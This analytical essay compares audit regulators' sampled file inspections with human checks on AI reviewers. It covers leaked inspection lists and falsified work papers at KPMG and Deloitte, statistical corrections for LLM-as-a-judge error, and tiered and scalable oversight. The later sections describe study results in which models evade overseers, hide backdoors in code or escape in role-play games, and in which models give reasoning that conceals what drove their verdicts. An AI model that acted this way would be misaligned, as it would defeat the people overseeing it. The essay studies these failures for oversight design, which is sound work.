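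The test would not need a large sample from every firm. Inspectors would need about 62 random audits in each group, or 124 altogether, to have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 10% from one of 30%. They would need about 200 in each group to tell 10% from 20%. The numbers required in practice would be higher, because audits by the same firm resemble one another and only 14 firms were on the annual cycle in 2024.

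Inspectors who already check partners' workloads could compare randomly selected audits by overloaded partners with randomly selected audits by their colleagues at the same firm. The two groups would have the same leaders, training and methods, so a difference in quality would be better evidence that workload matters. If the overloaded partners' audits were no worse, inspectors could stop treating workload as a key control and test something else.

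Those who read the files should not know how their colleagues rated the firm or the control, since they might look harder for faults where they expect them. The PCAOB could also record how many faults it expects at each firm before anyone opens a file. It would have to repeat the exercise periodically, because a control that prevented faults when junior staff did the testing may not prevent them when an AI tool does it.

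File reviews can calibrate process reviews only for faults that file reviewers can see. If a firm's teams write up tests they never carried out, both its system and its files may look good.

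## Leaked selections, altered files and missed failures

Sampled file review depends on auditors not knowing in advance which files inspectors will read, and on each file being an honest record of the audit. Regulators have documented cases at four firms, two in KPMG's global network and two in Deloitte's, where one of these conditions was not met. In at least two of the cases, the inspectors did not notice the problem.

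### KPMG's advance knowledge of inspections

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The SEC's accounting staff were highly critical, and KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how some senior KPMG partners tried to improve them.

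In 2015 KPMG hired an official from the PCAOB team that inspected it. The official brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the areas inspectors would examine and the criteria for choosing the audits. KPMG passed the criteria to a consultant it was paying to predict future selections. In March 2016 a PCAOB inspector who was angry at missing a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients on the new list.

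KPMG had already signed its opinions on these clients' accounts, but the rules gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Its national office reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and sent the audit teams suggested changes. To hide the purpose, a partner told the teams on 35 bank audits that the firm was gathering information for a routine monitoring programme. Some of the changes may have described work the teams had really done. But auditors have to finish their work before they sign, so the changes could not have strengthened the basis for the opinions.

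In earlier years the inspectors had criticised how KPMG audited banks' allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they had no comments on the general allowance. They considered two of the bank audits that the national office had reviewed so successful that the PCAOB wanted to understand why. After the leak came out, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of the allowance in six of them.

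If inspectors examined all seven reworked audits, a gap as large as none in seven versus six in ten would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Because the inspectors knew about the leak, they may have examined the replacements more closely, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, the gap is an unusually direct measure of how much advance knowledge can distort inspection results.

The damage depended on whether KPMG had already closed its audit files when it received a list. By the time it got the 2015 list, it had locked the papers for all but two of the audits, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them. KPMG could still tell partners why inspectors had picked their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. In 2017 KPMG received a list while the audits were still under way, and assigned extra specialists to two of them. The extra help may have improved those two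 audits, but inspectors could have learned little from them about audits that got no such help.

A KPMG partner's suspicion, rather than an inspection, exposed the scheme. In 2017 she was warned that inspectors had chosen her audit, and she suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. According to the SEC, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

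Process review might not have done better. The partners who used the lists led the office responsible for KPMG's quality control, and the firm had promoted its monitoring of bank audits as proof that it took quality seriously. Its training records were unreliable too. An inspector who checked them would have found that staff had passed their required courses, but auditors at all levels had shared exam answers. Some had also lowered the pass mark by altering the web link to an exam, in certain cases passing with under 25% of their answers correct. Nobody reported the answer sharing to KPMG's ethics hotline before the firm began investigating.

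### False papers about Carillion and Regenersis

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees auditors in the United Kingdom and inspects a sample of their work. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) gives a disciplinary tribunal's findings about two of these inspections. One covered KPMG's 2014 audit of Regenersis, a technology services company, and the other covered its 2016 audit of Carillion, a construction and services company.

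KPMG staff created or altered papers for both inspections and gave them to the inspectors. The Regenersis paper was about goodwill, the part of the price paid for a business that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. The Carillion papers were minutes of meetings at the end of the audit and a paper on how the team had chosen contracts to test. The goodwill and contracts papers also falsely stated that the team had done certain work. Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham (2023), in *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG*, explain that the staff passed the papers off as original audit papers that had been left out of the file by mistake.

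The excuse was plausible because honest teams do misfile documents. The PCAOB's comment procedure allows for this by letting firms produce missing documents. But a careless team can learn from the inspectors' questions which document to invent.

KPMG found the suspect Carillion papers during its own review of the audit, according to City AM's *Watchdog investigation into KPMG's Carillion audit at 'critical stage'*. KPMG reported them, and the FRC opened an investigation in November 2018 and extended it to Regenersis in July 2019. The tribunal said the misconduct came to light only because KPMG had reported it.

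The tribunal fined KPMG £20 million, reduced to £14.4 million because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and admitted liability. The partner in charge of the Carillion audit received a £250,000 fine and a ten-year exclusion from the accountants' professional body. Three other former employees received smaller fines and exclusions of seven or eight years. The discount weakens the deterrent a little but seems sensible, because a firm that finds false papers in its own files would otherwise have a strong reason to keep quiet. In this case, the FRC had no other way of finding out.

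### Altered papers at Deloitte Brazil

Deloitte's Brazilian firm audited the 2010 accounts of Gol, an airline, without enough evidence about its revenue and its deposits for aircraft maintenance. Before a PCAOB inspection in 2012, the partner in charge told junior staff to alter the audit papers to hide known faults. Senior partners obstructed the PCAOB's subsequent inquiry, and staff lied about what they had done during the formal investigation that followed. The firm's chairman knew about the alterations and agreed to keep misleading the investigators, according to the PCAOB (2017).

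The firm's own investigation eventually found that staff had altered 56 papers from the annual audit and 14 from quarterly reviews, according to Going Concern's *Deloitte's Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits*. The firm paid $8 million, then the largest penalty the PCAOB had imposed, and the PCAOB (2016) also sanctioned 12 former partners and staff.

Inspection may deserve more credit here than in the KPMG cases, since the inquiry followed the inspection and the inspectors may have raised the first doubts. But reading the file wasn't enough to establish the deception. The PCAOB established it through an investigation in which it questioned witnesses and, after long obstruction, obtained the firm's admission.

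On the same day, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Mexican firm $750,000. The firm had repeatedly archived its files late, which made it easier for staff to alter them. According to the PCAOB (2016), three auditors also deleted and altered papers that the firm had already archived. They did this to prepare for an internal inspection, and two of them later gave the altered papers to the PCAOB. Archiving therefore offers little protection if the people whose work is archived can still change the files.

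### What inspectors knew before large companies failed

Carillion is one of the few large corporate failures where outsiders know that the audit regulator had already examined the audit. Inspectors from the regulator, the FRC, reviewed parts of the 2016 audit during 2017. Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, confirms that they did so before the company collapsed in January 2018.

The inspectors had picked the right company and at least one of the right subjects. One of the false papers concerned the choice of contracts for testing, and the FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* later found that KPMG had very little evidence for £1.4 billion of contract revenue in 2016. The inspectors' failure was in not recognising that the papers were false.

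Neither the FRC's announcement of the sanctions nor its *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) gives the overall grade the inspectors awarded. But the FRC opened its investigation of the audit itself only on January 26, 2018, after Carillion collapsed, so the inspectors probably hadn't found anything alarming enough to prompt one sooner. The FRC did not sanction KPMG for the quality of its Carillion audits until October 2023.

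The FRC's sample was more useful as a measure of KPMG's work in general. Half of the firm's inspected audits needed more than limited improvements, up from 35% a year earlier, according to The Independent's *KPMG singled out for increased scrutiny by accounting watchdog*. But the FRC published this result after Carillion had failed.

For some other large failures, the law prevents outsiders from learning whether inspectors had examined the audit. Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. German inspectors reviewed 141 Big Four audit files between mid-2016 and the end of 2019, but the government said in August 2020 that it did not know whether Wirecard's was among them. The inspectors face criminal penalties for revealing what they inspect, according to *Zur Rolle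 der Wirtschaftsprüfer im Wirecard-Skandal*, the government's reply to questions from members of parliament.

Even a full inspection might not have exposed the fraud. According to the German government, its inspectors do not repeat any part of an audit and do not primarily look for errors in a company's accounts. The inspectorate opened an inquiry into EY in October 2019 because of reports in the *Financial Times*, although critics had publicly accused Wirecard of false accounting since at least 2016. EY received a €500,000 penalty and a two-year ban on new listed audit clients in Germany, according to The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY's Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024).

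American law is similarly restrictive. After Silicon Valley Bank and two other KPMG clients failed in 2023, the PCAOB told Senate investigators that it had no authority to identify inspected audits, even to Congress. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, recommends changing this.

There is some case for keeping inspections secret while a company is in business, because news of a bad audit could frighten its lenders. The case is much weaker once the company has failed. If overseers then disclosed whether they had inspected its recent audits and what they found, outsiders could start to work out how often inspections miss the audits that matter most.

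### Faults that sampled file review tends to miss

These cases and the statistics of sampling suggest that an overseer who reads a sample of files is likely to miss six kinds of fault.

| Fault | Possible remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rare disaster in an audit that nobody selects | Tips from insiders | Time spent on mistaken or malicious complaints |
| A fault outside the areas inspectors read | Late notice, with some areas drawn at random | Less preparation, and less time for the riskiest areas |
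| Papers that auditors altered or invented after signing | An archive that the audit firm cannot change | Honest teams can't easily add papers they misfiled |
| A client's fraud that left no trace in the audit file | Evidence from banks and other outsiders | New legal powers and much more work per audit |
| An error that the whole profession shares | Evidence from outside the profession | Disputes about what auditors should have known |
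| Harm that occurs before the inspection | Tips and checks while the audit is under way | The overseer becomes partly responsible for the audit |

Tips are valuable because insiders often know where the problem is. Inspectors who read 64 of 1,000 audits at random have a 6.4% chance of reading the one disastrous audit. If insiders would report such an audit 30% of the time, and 1% of the other audits also attracted a complaint, inspectors would have about ten complaints to follow up and a 30% chance that the disastrous audit was among them. Even if each complaint took several times as long as an ordinary file review, following up complaints would be a much better way to find the disastrous audit.

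But people have to be willing to come forward, and KPMG's silent ethics hotline shows they may not be. The Senate report proposes that the PCAOB pay for useful information, as the SEC does. The SEC gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, and by 2024 its programme had recovered more than $6.3 billion with the help of 444 informants.

Tips also have to reach someone with a reason to act on them. Early in its 2022 audit of Signature Bank, another of the failed banks, KPMG learned that a whistleblower had alleged widespread mortgage fraud. According to the Senate report, KPMG relied on an oral summary from the bank's law firm and did not review the allegations independently. An overseer that received such tips directly could at least have asked KPMG what it had done about them.

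Late notice helps with faults outside the usual areas because auditors can't prepare one part of a file in advance, but it doesn't help inspectors cover more of the file. If inspectors have a 6.4% chance of selecting the one disastrous audit and read a randomly chosen quarter of each file they select, the chance that they read the faulty part is 0.064 × 0.25, or 1.6%.

Giving KPMG later notice would not have prevented the leak by itself, because the names came from the PCAOB's staff. An overseer can reduce this risk by letting fewer people see the list, or by making some of the selections only after the firm has locked its files. Late selection gives inspectors less time to assemble a team that knows the client's industry, which matters more for a bank than for a shop.

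Locking files early seems to take little effort for the protection it gives. KPMG now assembles and locks its electronic papers within two business days of the audit report, so a large firm can manage a much shorter deadline than 45 days. Auditors should still be able to add a paper later if the archive records who added it and when. Inspectors could then consider the late paper but treat it with suspicion. An outside custodian, or software that keeps every earlier version, would deal with the problem at Deloitte's Mexican firm, but neither would stop an auditor from fabricating a test before signing.

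Outside evidence is the best protection against a file that is complete but wrong. At Wirecard, a KPMG team conducting a special audit looked for bank records of the accounts that supposedly held large amounts of cash. According to the NZ Herald, the team's leader told German members of parliament that there were none for 2016 to 2018, and that the work "was not rocket science". If cash was one of the areas under review, a careful file reviewer might have noticed that EY had no confirmation from the banks. But if a client forges a convincing confirmation, the file may look perfect, and the overseer can learn the truth only by asking the bank.

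An overseer could choose one or two large balances in each inspected audit and confirm them directly with the bank or customer. Confirming everything this way would turn each inspection into a second audit. Even for a few balances, American inspectors would need new powers, because they have no direct access to a client's books. Foreign banks might also refuse to answer.

Emails can also help expose falsified files, because people who falsify a file seldom falsify all the related messages. KPMG emails from the time were fundamental to the tribunal's decisions about the Carillion papers. Reading emails for every inspected audit would be slow and intrusive, so it makes more sense to read them when a paper's date or origin looks doubtful.

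Errors that the whole profession shares are harder to address. The partners who led KPMG's audits of the three American banks told the Senate investigators that auditors are not responsible for assessing whether a client's strategy is risky or reckless. Dan Goelzer, a former PCAOB member, said in Bloomberg Government's *KPMG's Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* that a clean opinion does not necessarily mean a company is stable. They may well be right about what the standards require. But inspectors check audits against those same standards, so if the standards overlook something important, a file can pass inspection and still be of little use to investors.

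An overseer can look for such gaps by comparing audits with what other people knew. For example, the Federal Reserve warned KPMG in April 2022 about "foundational weaknesses" in Silicon Valley Bank's internal audit department, and KPMG decided that the warning had no implications for its audit. An overseer could test whether such warnings are useful by comparing many failed companies with similar survivors, since almost any warning looks important in hindsight if only the failures are studied.

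Silicon Valley Bank also shows how little time an overseer may have. It collapsed 14 days after KPMG signed its audit opinion. PCAOB inspectors examine completed audits, so they had no realistic chance to inspect this one before the collapse, though they could have found weaknesses in an earlier year's audit. It is unclear whether a better audit would have saved the bank, since regulators blamed its managers. The Senate report takes no position on whether KPMG broke auditing standards. Checking audits before the auditor signs could prevent some harm, but inspectors might later be reluctant to criticise work they had let pass.

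### Why the cases give no frequency

These cases can't show how often auditors deceive inspectors, because they are only the ones somebody discovered. Four known cases imply about eight in total if regulators discover half of all such cases, and about 200 if they discover one in 50. The orders don't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

Counts of enforcement cases have the same weakness. The PCAOB's enforcement director said that most of its non-cooperation cases involved altered papers, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2017). Altering papers may be the most common way to mislead inspectors, or it may be the easiest to prove. The FRC opened seven investigations into auditors and accountants in 2025/26, for all kinds of suspected misconduct. That small number could mean that auditors are honest or that the FRC seldom hears about those who aren't.

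During a £2 billion negligence trial over the collapse of NMC Health, a hospital operator, EY was accused of misleading the FRC about its audit. The case ended without a judgment, so the court never ruled on the allegation (Bubb Humfryes, *NMC Health v EY*, 2026).

An overseer could use a random sample to measure one kind of deception, the alteration of audit files before inspection. Firms would deposit a sealed copy of every audit file with an outside custodian soon after signing, and the overseer would compare a random sample of these copies with the files that inspectors later received. If 300 pairs all matched, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the alteration rate at about 1%. The comparison would have to include audits completed before firms knew about it, or it would measure only how they behave when they expect to be caught.

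## People checking samples of AI reviewers' judgments

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 insurance claims. An AI reviewer reads every decision and marks it sound or faulty, and people then read 500 of them to see how good the AI reviewer is. The AI reviewer is the first tier and the people are the second, as with an audit firm and its inspectorate, except that the first tier examines everything.

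Researchers call an AI reviewer an "LLM-as-a-judge", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a function that takes a piece of work and some context for evaluating it, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, train them and filter their training data, so a reviewer's systematic mistake can become part of the next model.

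### Correcting an AI reviewer's average

The AI reviewer in the example flags 8% of the decisions. The true fault rate could be quite different, because the reviewer misses some faults and flags some sound decisions. Having it read another 10,000 claims would not help, since it would make the same kinds of mistake. The random sample checked by people does not have this bias, but 500 decisions give only a rough estimate.

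Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine the two sources, whatever kind of AI system produced the verdicts. In the example, their method has four steps:

1. The AI reviewer judges all 10,000 decisions.
2. People judge a random 500, preferably without seeing the AI reviewer's verdicts.
3. An analyst calculates how far the AI reviewer's fault rate on those 500 differs from the people's.
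4. The analyst subtracts that difference from the AI reviewer's fault rate on the other 9,500.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share that the AI reviewer flags among the decisions that people did not read, and m is the number of decisions that people read. For each of those m decisions, Ŷⱼ is the AI reviewer's verdict and Yⱼ is the person's, where 1 means faulty and 0 means sound.

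Suppose people find that 50 of the 500 decisions, or 10%, are faulty. The AI reviewer flagged 30 of those 50 and nine of the 450 sound ones, 39 in total, or 7.8%. Its rate was 2.2 percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 8.0% + 2.2 points = 10.2%. This is slightly above 10% because the AI reviewer flagged a slightly higher share of the other 9,500 decisions than of the 500. The sample apparently had a slightly lower share of faulty decisions than the rest, and the method adjusts for that.

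The standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the people's sample alone. To get the same precision without the AI reviewer, people would have to read about 730 decisions, so its 9,500 verdicts add only as much information as about 230 human ones. With an AI reviewer that caught 90% of faults and wrongly flagged 1% of sound decisions, the 500 human verdicts would be as informative as about 1,900 without one.

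Using a bad AI reviewer's judgments can make the estimate worse than ignoring them would. The table shows results from Chen and colleagues' formulas for two reviewers, assuming a true fault rate of 10% and 500 human verdicts.

| Method | Standard error if the AI reviewer catches 60% of faults and flags 2% of sound work | Standard error if it catches 30% of faults and flags 10% of sound work |
|---|---|---|
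| People's 500 verdicts alone | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.6 points | About 7 points |

The tuned version multiplies the AI reviewer's verdicts by a weight estimated from the data. The best weight is about 0.7 for the better reviewer and 0.16 for the worse one, so the worse reviewer's verdicts have little effect on the estimate. With enough human verdicts, tuning ensures that using the AI reviewer does not make the estimate worse.

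The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, works from the reviewer's error rates. It is the general form of an earlier calculation, in which inspectors with 50% sensitivity who report faults in 20% of audits imply a true rate of 40%. If the AI reviewer also flags a share f of sound work, the formula is

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (sensitivity − f)

Chen and colleagues proved that the Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples, but it can be more reliable when the human sample is old. Suppose people checked last month's claims, when 5% of decisions were faulty, and this month 10% are. The better AI reviewer would have flagged 4.9% last month and would flag 7.8% this month. Prediction-powered inference adds last month's 0.1-point gap to this month's 7.8% and gets 7.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (7.8 − 2)/(60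 − 2), which is the correct 10%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this type partly for that reason. The result holds only if the AI reviewer's error rates have stayed the same, and they may change if a new model is doing the work. A fresh random sample is safer when people have time to read one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a compromise, a maximum-likelihood estimate with limits on how bad the reviewer can be.

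Other researchers have confirmed that the original method works when its assumptions hold. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, unlike those of an earlier method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes software for these corrections, cites evidence that with very few human verdicts, the method can do worse than using those verdicts alone. The software therefore requires at least 15 human verdicts. That is low for measuring faults, because if 10% of decisions were faulty, a random sample of 15 would still contain no faulty ones about a fifth of the time.

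### Why a corrected rate does not find the faults

An accurate fault rate helps the insurer decide whether to keep using the AI system, but it does not show which claims to reopen. Of the roughly 1,000 faulty decisions in the example, the AI reviewer passes about 400. The sample that people check includes about 20 of those, and the other 380 or so stand.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of human oversight in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, a person corrects individual outputs before they do harm, as a radiologist might correct an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many outputs, then retrain the system or change how the organisation uses it. A corrected fault rate is useful for systemic oversight.

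Even the estimated rate is unreliable when faults are rare. Suppose the AI reviewer passes ten catastrophic decisions among the 10,000. A random sample of 500 contains none of them about 60% of the time. The analyst would then find no catastrophic misses to correct for, and the usual standard error would make the result look precise when it isn't. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty by showing that up to 0.6% of decisions, or about 60, could be catastrophic ones that the reviewer missed.

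All these corrections also treat the people's verdicts as right, so they do nothing about faults that the people overlook. Sometimes the verdicts described as human come partly from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) compared AI reviewers' scores with reference scores for 54 directories of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model adjusted to match those experts had scored the other 39. The paper discloses this and calls it a real weakness.

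### Which cases reach people

People can read the cases that AI reviewers pass up to them instead of a random sample. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like this for medical questions. AI agents with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist sit in three tiers, with up to three agents in the first, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent rates a case's risk, gives its confidence and reasons, and recommends whether to send the case up. The tier above can refuse it. The second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases sent to it, and the third accepted 70.1%.

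Safety scores fell most when Kim and colleagues removed the first tier. Putting the most capable models in that tier and weaker ones above did nearly as well as using the most capable models in every tier. This makes sense because an agent higher up can't correct a mistake in a case it never receives. An organisation that can afford only one good AI reviewer should probably have it read everything rather than save it for the difficult cases.

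The system tended to refer cases to humans when its final agent was more confident. It had rated most of the cases with very high confidence as high or critical risk. It is reasonable to want a doctor's opinion on a life-threatening case even if the system's confidence is high. But if the agents confidently and wrongly rate a case as low risk, no human will see it.

Six doctors tested the system on 20 triage scenarios, which involve deciding whom to treat first. The system got eight right (40%) by itself and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors averaged 51.8% without the system. The feedback corrected four answers and made none wrong, which is encouraging, but if feedback had no real effect, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would still happen one time in eight. The doctors agreed moderately well about when the system needed human oversight, but showed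 no agreement on whether it had identified the main safety risks.

How much human review a system needs depends on how easy its mistakes are to pick out. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit patient records in 750 cases, answering questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability under the same kind of escalation policy, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference of about a quarter in human workload.

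Small changes to a model's instructions or output format can also change how many of its answers are sent to a person. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations with different instructions and output formats. A rule sent an answer to a person if its score, the model's probability for a topic code at one point in its output, was below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers, depending on the configuration, although accuracy barely varied. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the point where the score was taken could come before the final answer, so the same score could mean different things.

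Escalated cases, like risk-based audit selections, reveal little about the rest, so people also need to read a random sample of the cases that the AI reviewers passed.

### Mistakes that AI systems share

One way to find doubtful cases is to have several AI reviewers judge each case and send people the cases on which they disagree. If five reviewers each caught 80% of faults and made independent mistakes, all five would miss the same fault only 0.03% of the time, compared with 20% if they were identical copies.

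Yorke's results are closer to the second case. The eight configurations were between 68.2% and 70.3% accurate, measured against topics assigned by human coders. The configurations disagreed with each other on 24.3% of the questions, or roughly 290. But on another 191 questions, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one.

The standard configuration made about 365 errors. People who read only the disputed questions would find about 174 of them, twice as many as in a random sample of the same size, so disagreement is a useful sign of risk. They would miss the other 191, more than half. Some of these may be the coders' mistakes, since a question about hospital funding could reasonably count as either health or public spending, but probably not all of them are.

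Running the same configuration again adds even less. When Yorke ran the standard configuration five times, pairs of runs disagreed on only 2.8% of labels.

Using different models should help, though perhaps less each year. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what is expected by chance. It found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as they become more capable. It also found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If someone uses an AI reviewer to choose between two models, the one more similar to the reviewer therefore has an unfair advantage. People would have to check a separate sample of each model's work, since a correction based on one model's mistakes could be wrong for the other.

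Many organisations will find it convenient to use related models as agents and as reviewers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* used a single model family for every agent and reviewer, so its results cannot show whether the problems it found were specific to that family. An audit firm that employed its own inspectors would face similar doubts.

### Overseeing a more capable system

An AI reviewer may also be less capable than the system it reviews. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one model tries to get past an overseer model. They gave each model one rating for evading oversight and another for overseeing, both on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to win ten games out of 11. They then estimated how both ratings rise with general capability, measured by the models'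 positions on a public leaderboard.

The table shows their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points more capable than the initial overseer, with the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
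| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

The debate result is worse than it looks because an overseer who guessed would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

In each "step" in this study, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, and so on up to the system that people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so an extra step adds another chance to fail, although it also makes each contest more even. This differs from the ordinary hierarchies of reviewers described so far, where an extra tier gives somebody another chance to catch a fault.

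Whether extra oversight steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose the system is 400 points more capable than the trusted overseer, and each extra point of capability adds one point of skill at the oversight game. If overseers have a 400-point advantage against equally capable systems, direct oversight works 50% of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises this to 58%, since both steps must succeed and each does so 76% of the time. If neither side has an advantage, direct oversight works 9% of the time. Adding the intermediate model then lowers this to 6%, because each step succeeds only 24% of the time.

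In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, capability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents, so the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers had the advantage at lower capability levels but lost it at higher ones, and two steps were best only for intermediate gaps.

Backdoor Code also tests AI reviewers with planted errors. A model had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer to one chosen input, and another model then looked for anything suspicious. More capable models succeeded more often, but only because they more often produced a working backdoor, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable models.

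These results are a reason for concern, but the percentages are not forecasts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and researchers prompted them to act as adversaries. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for longer chains, assuming that the steps were independent. If the models in a chain share a blind spot, the same trick could work at every step.

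### Written reasoning as a work paper

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. An overseer can read this reasoning as a PCAOB inspector reads an auditor's work papers, and should be similarly cautious because the reviewer being examined produced the record. Even without deception, an AI reviewer's reasoning can mislead by leaving out something that affected the verdict, or by giving a plausible argument for a verdict the model would have reached without it.

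An overseer can test whether an AI reviewer's stated reasoning reveals the real cause of its judgments by changing the input. Suppose the reviewer has marked 100 decisions as faulty. The overseer adds a note to each saying that a senior manager has approved it, and the reviewer now marks 30 of them as sound. If its reasoning mentions the approval in only 12 of those 30 cases, it has revealed the real cause 40% of the time. The reasoning could be more or less faithful about other kinds of influence. Inspectors can't run this test on human auditors, who would remember seeing the file before.

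Another advantage of AI oversight is that other software can record what the reviewer did. Chatrath and colleagues' testbed keeps the searches, documents and calculations behind each verdict. For example, to decide whether a scan injured a patient's kidneys, a system has to compare the patient's blood creatinine levels from before and after the scan. If the log shows that the system never opened the later results, anything it wrote about them is unsupported, however confident it sounds.

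An AI reviewer's log can show that the system opened a document. A PCAOB inspector who reads that an auditor visited a warehouse has no comparable record to check. But the log doesn't show how the system interpreted the document, so the written reasoning remains the main account of that. The log also has to be kept where the AI system can't alter it, or it has the same weakness as the archive at Deloitte's Mexican firm.

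### Testing whether people understand the work

The second tier can also fail if people stop understanding what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more.

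Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public software projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. This does not necessarily mean reviewers are doing less, because regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183%. If the amount of code is 2.8 times as large and comments per line fall to 46%, total comments rise by about 30%.

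The proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defence. Auditors with long-term access to an AI developer choose one piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the developer trains its models. They study it without telling the researchers responsible, then call those researchers to a meeting at short notice. The researchers have to explain the design, how the code behaves, what they tried and what they found. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to answer the questions.

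Every important aspect needs at least one person on the team who understands it well enough. Nobody has to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail blocks any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, and a unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board.

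Auditors would choose some of the work for its importance or because of warning signs, and some at random. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 16%. And if auditors recognise only 60% of the teams that don't understand their work, the 99% chance in the first case falls to 94%.

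No AI developer has tried the proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that developing the grading criteria will take practical experience. Researchers could cram before the meeting, though the short notice and the auditors' follow-up questions make that harder. Auditors who rely on the developer for access may be reluctant to fail anyone, and so may the assessors that some developers have agreed to embed in their offices.

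A team can also understand its experiment perfectly and still have made a mistake in it. Like process review, comprehension audits check whether people can oversee the work, not whether the work is right. Auditors could get more objective evidence by planting a fault in a copy of the team's code and asking the team to find it. A trial of comprehension audits still seems well worth the researchers' time, because a team's approval adds nothing to its AI systems' approval if nobody on the team can explain what those systems did.

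### Whether AI removes the need to sample

AI could make it affordable to read every file. Kim and colleagues' whole system of agents cost about a tenth of a cent per case on the examples they priced. An audit file is far longer than a medical question, but having an AI reviewer read one surely costs a tiny fraction of the roughly $160,000 that the PCAOB spends on each engagement it reviews.

Having an AI reviewer read every audit would greatly improve the odds of finding one disastrous audit among 1,000. Inspectors who read 64 at random and notice half of the bad ones they read have a 3.2% chance of finding it. If an AI reviewer first reads all 1,000, catching 80% of disastrous audits and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones, it flags about 50. That is few enough for the inspectors to read them all, and their chance of finding the disastrous audit rises to 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

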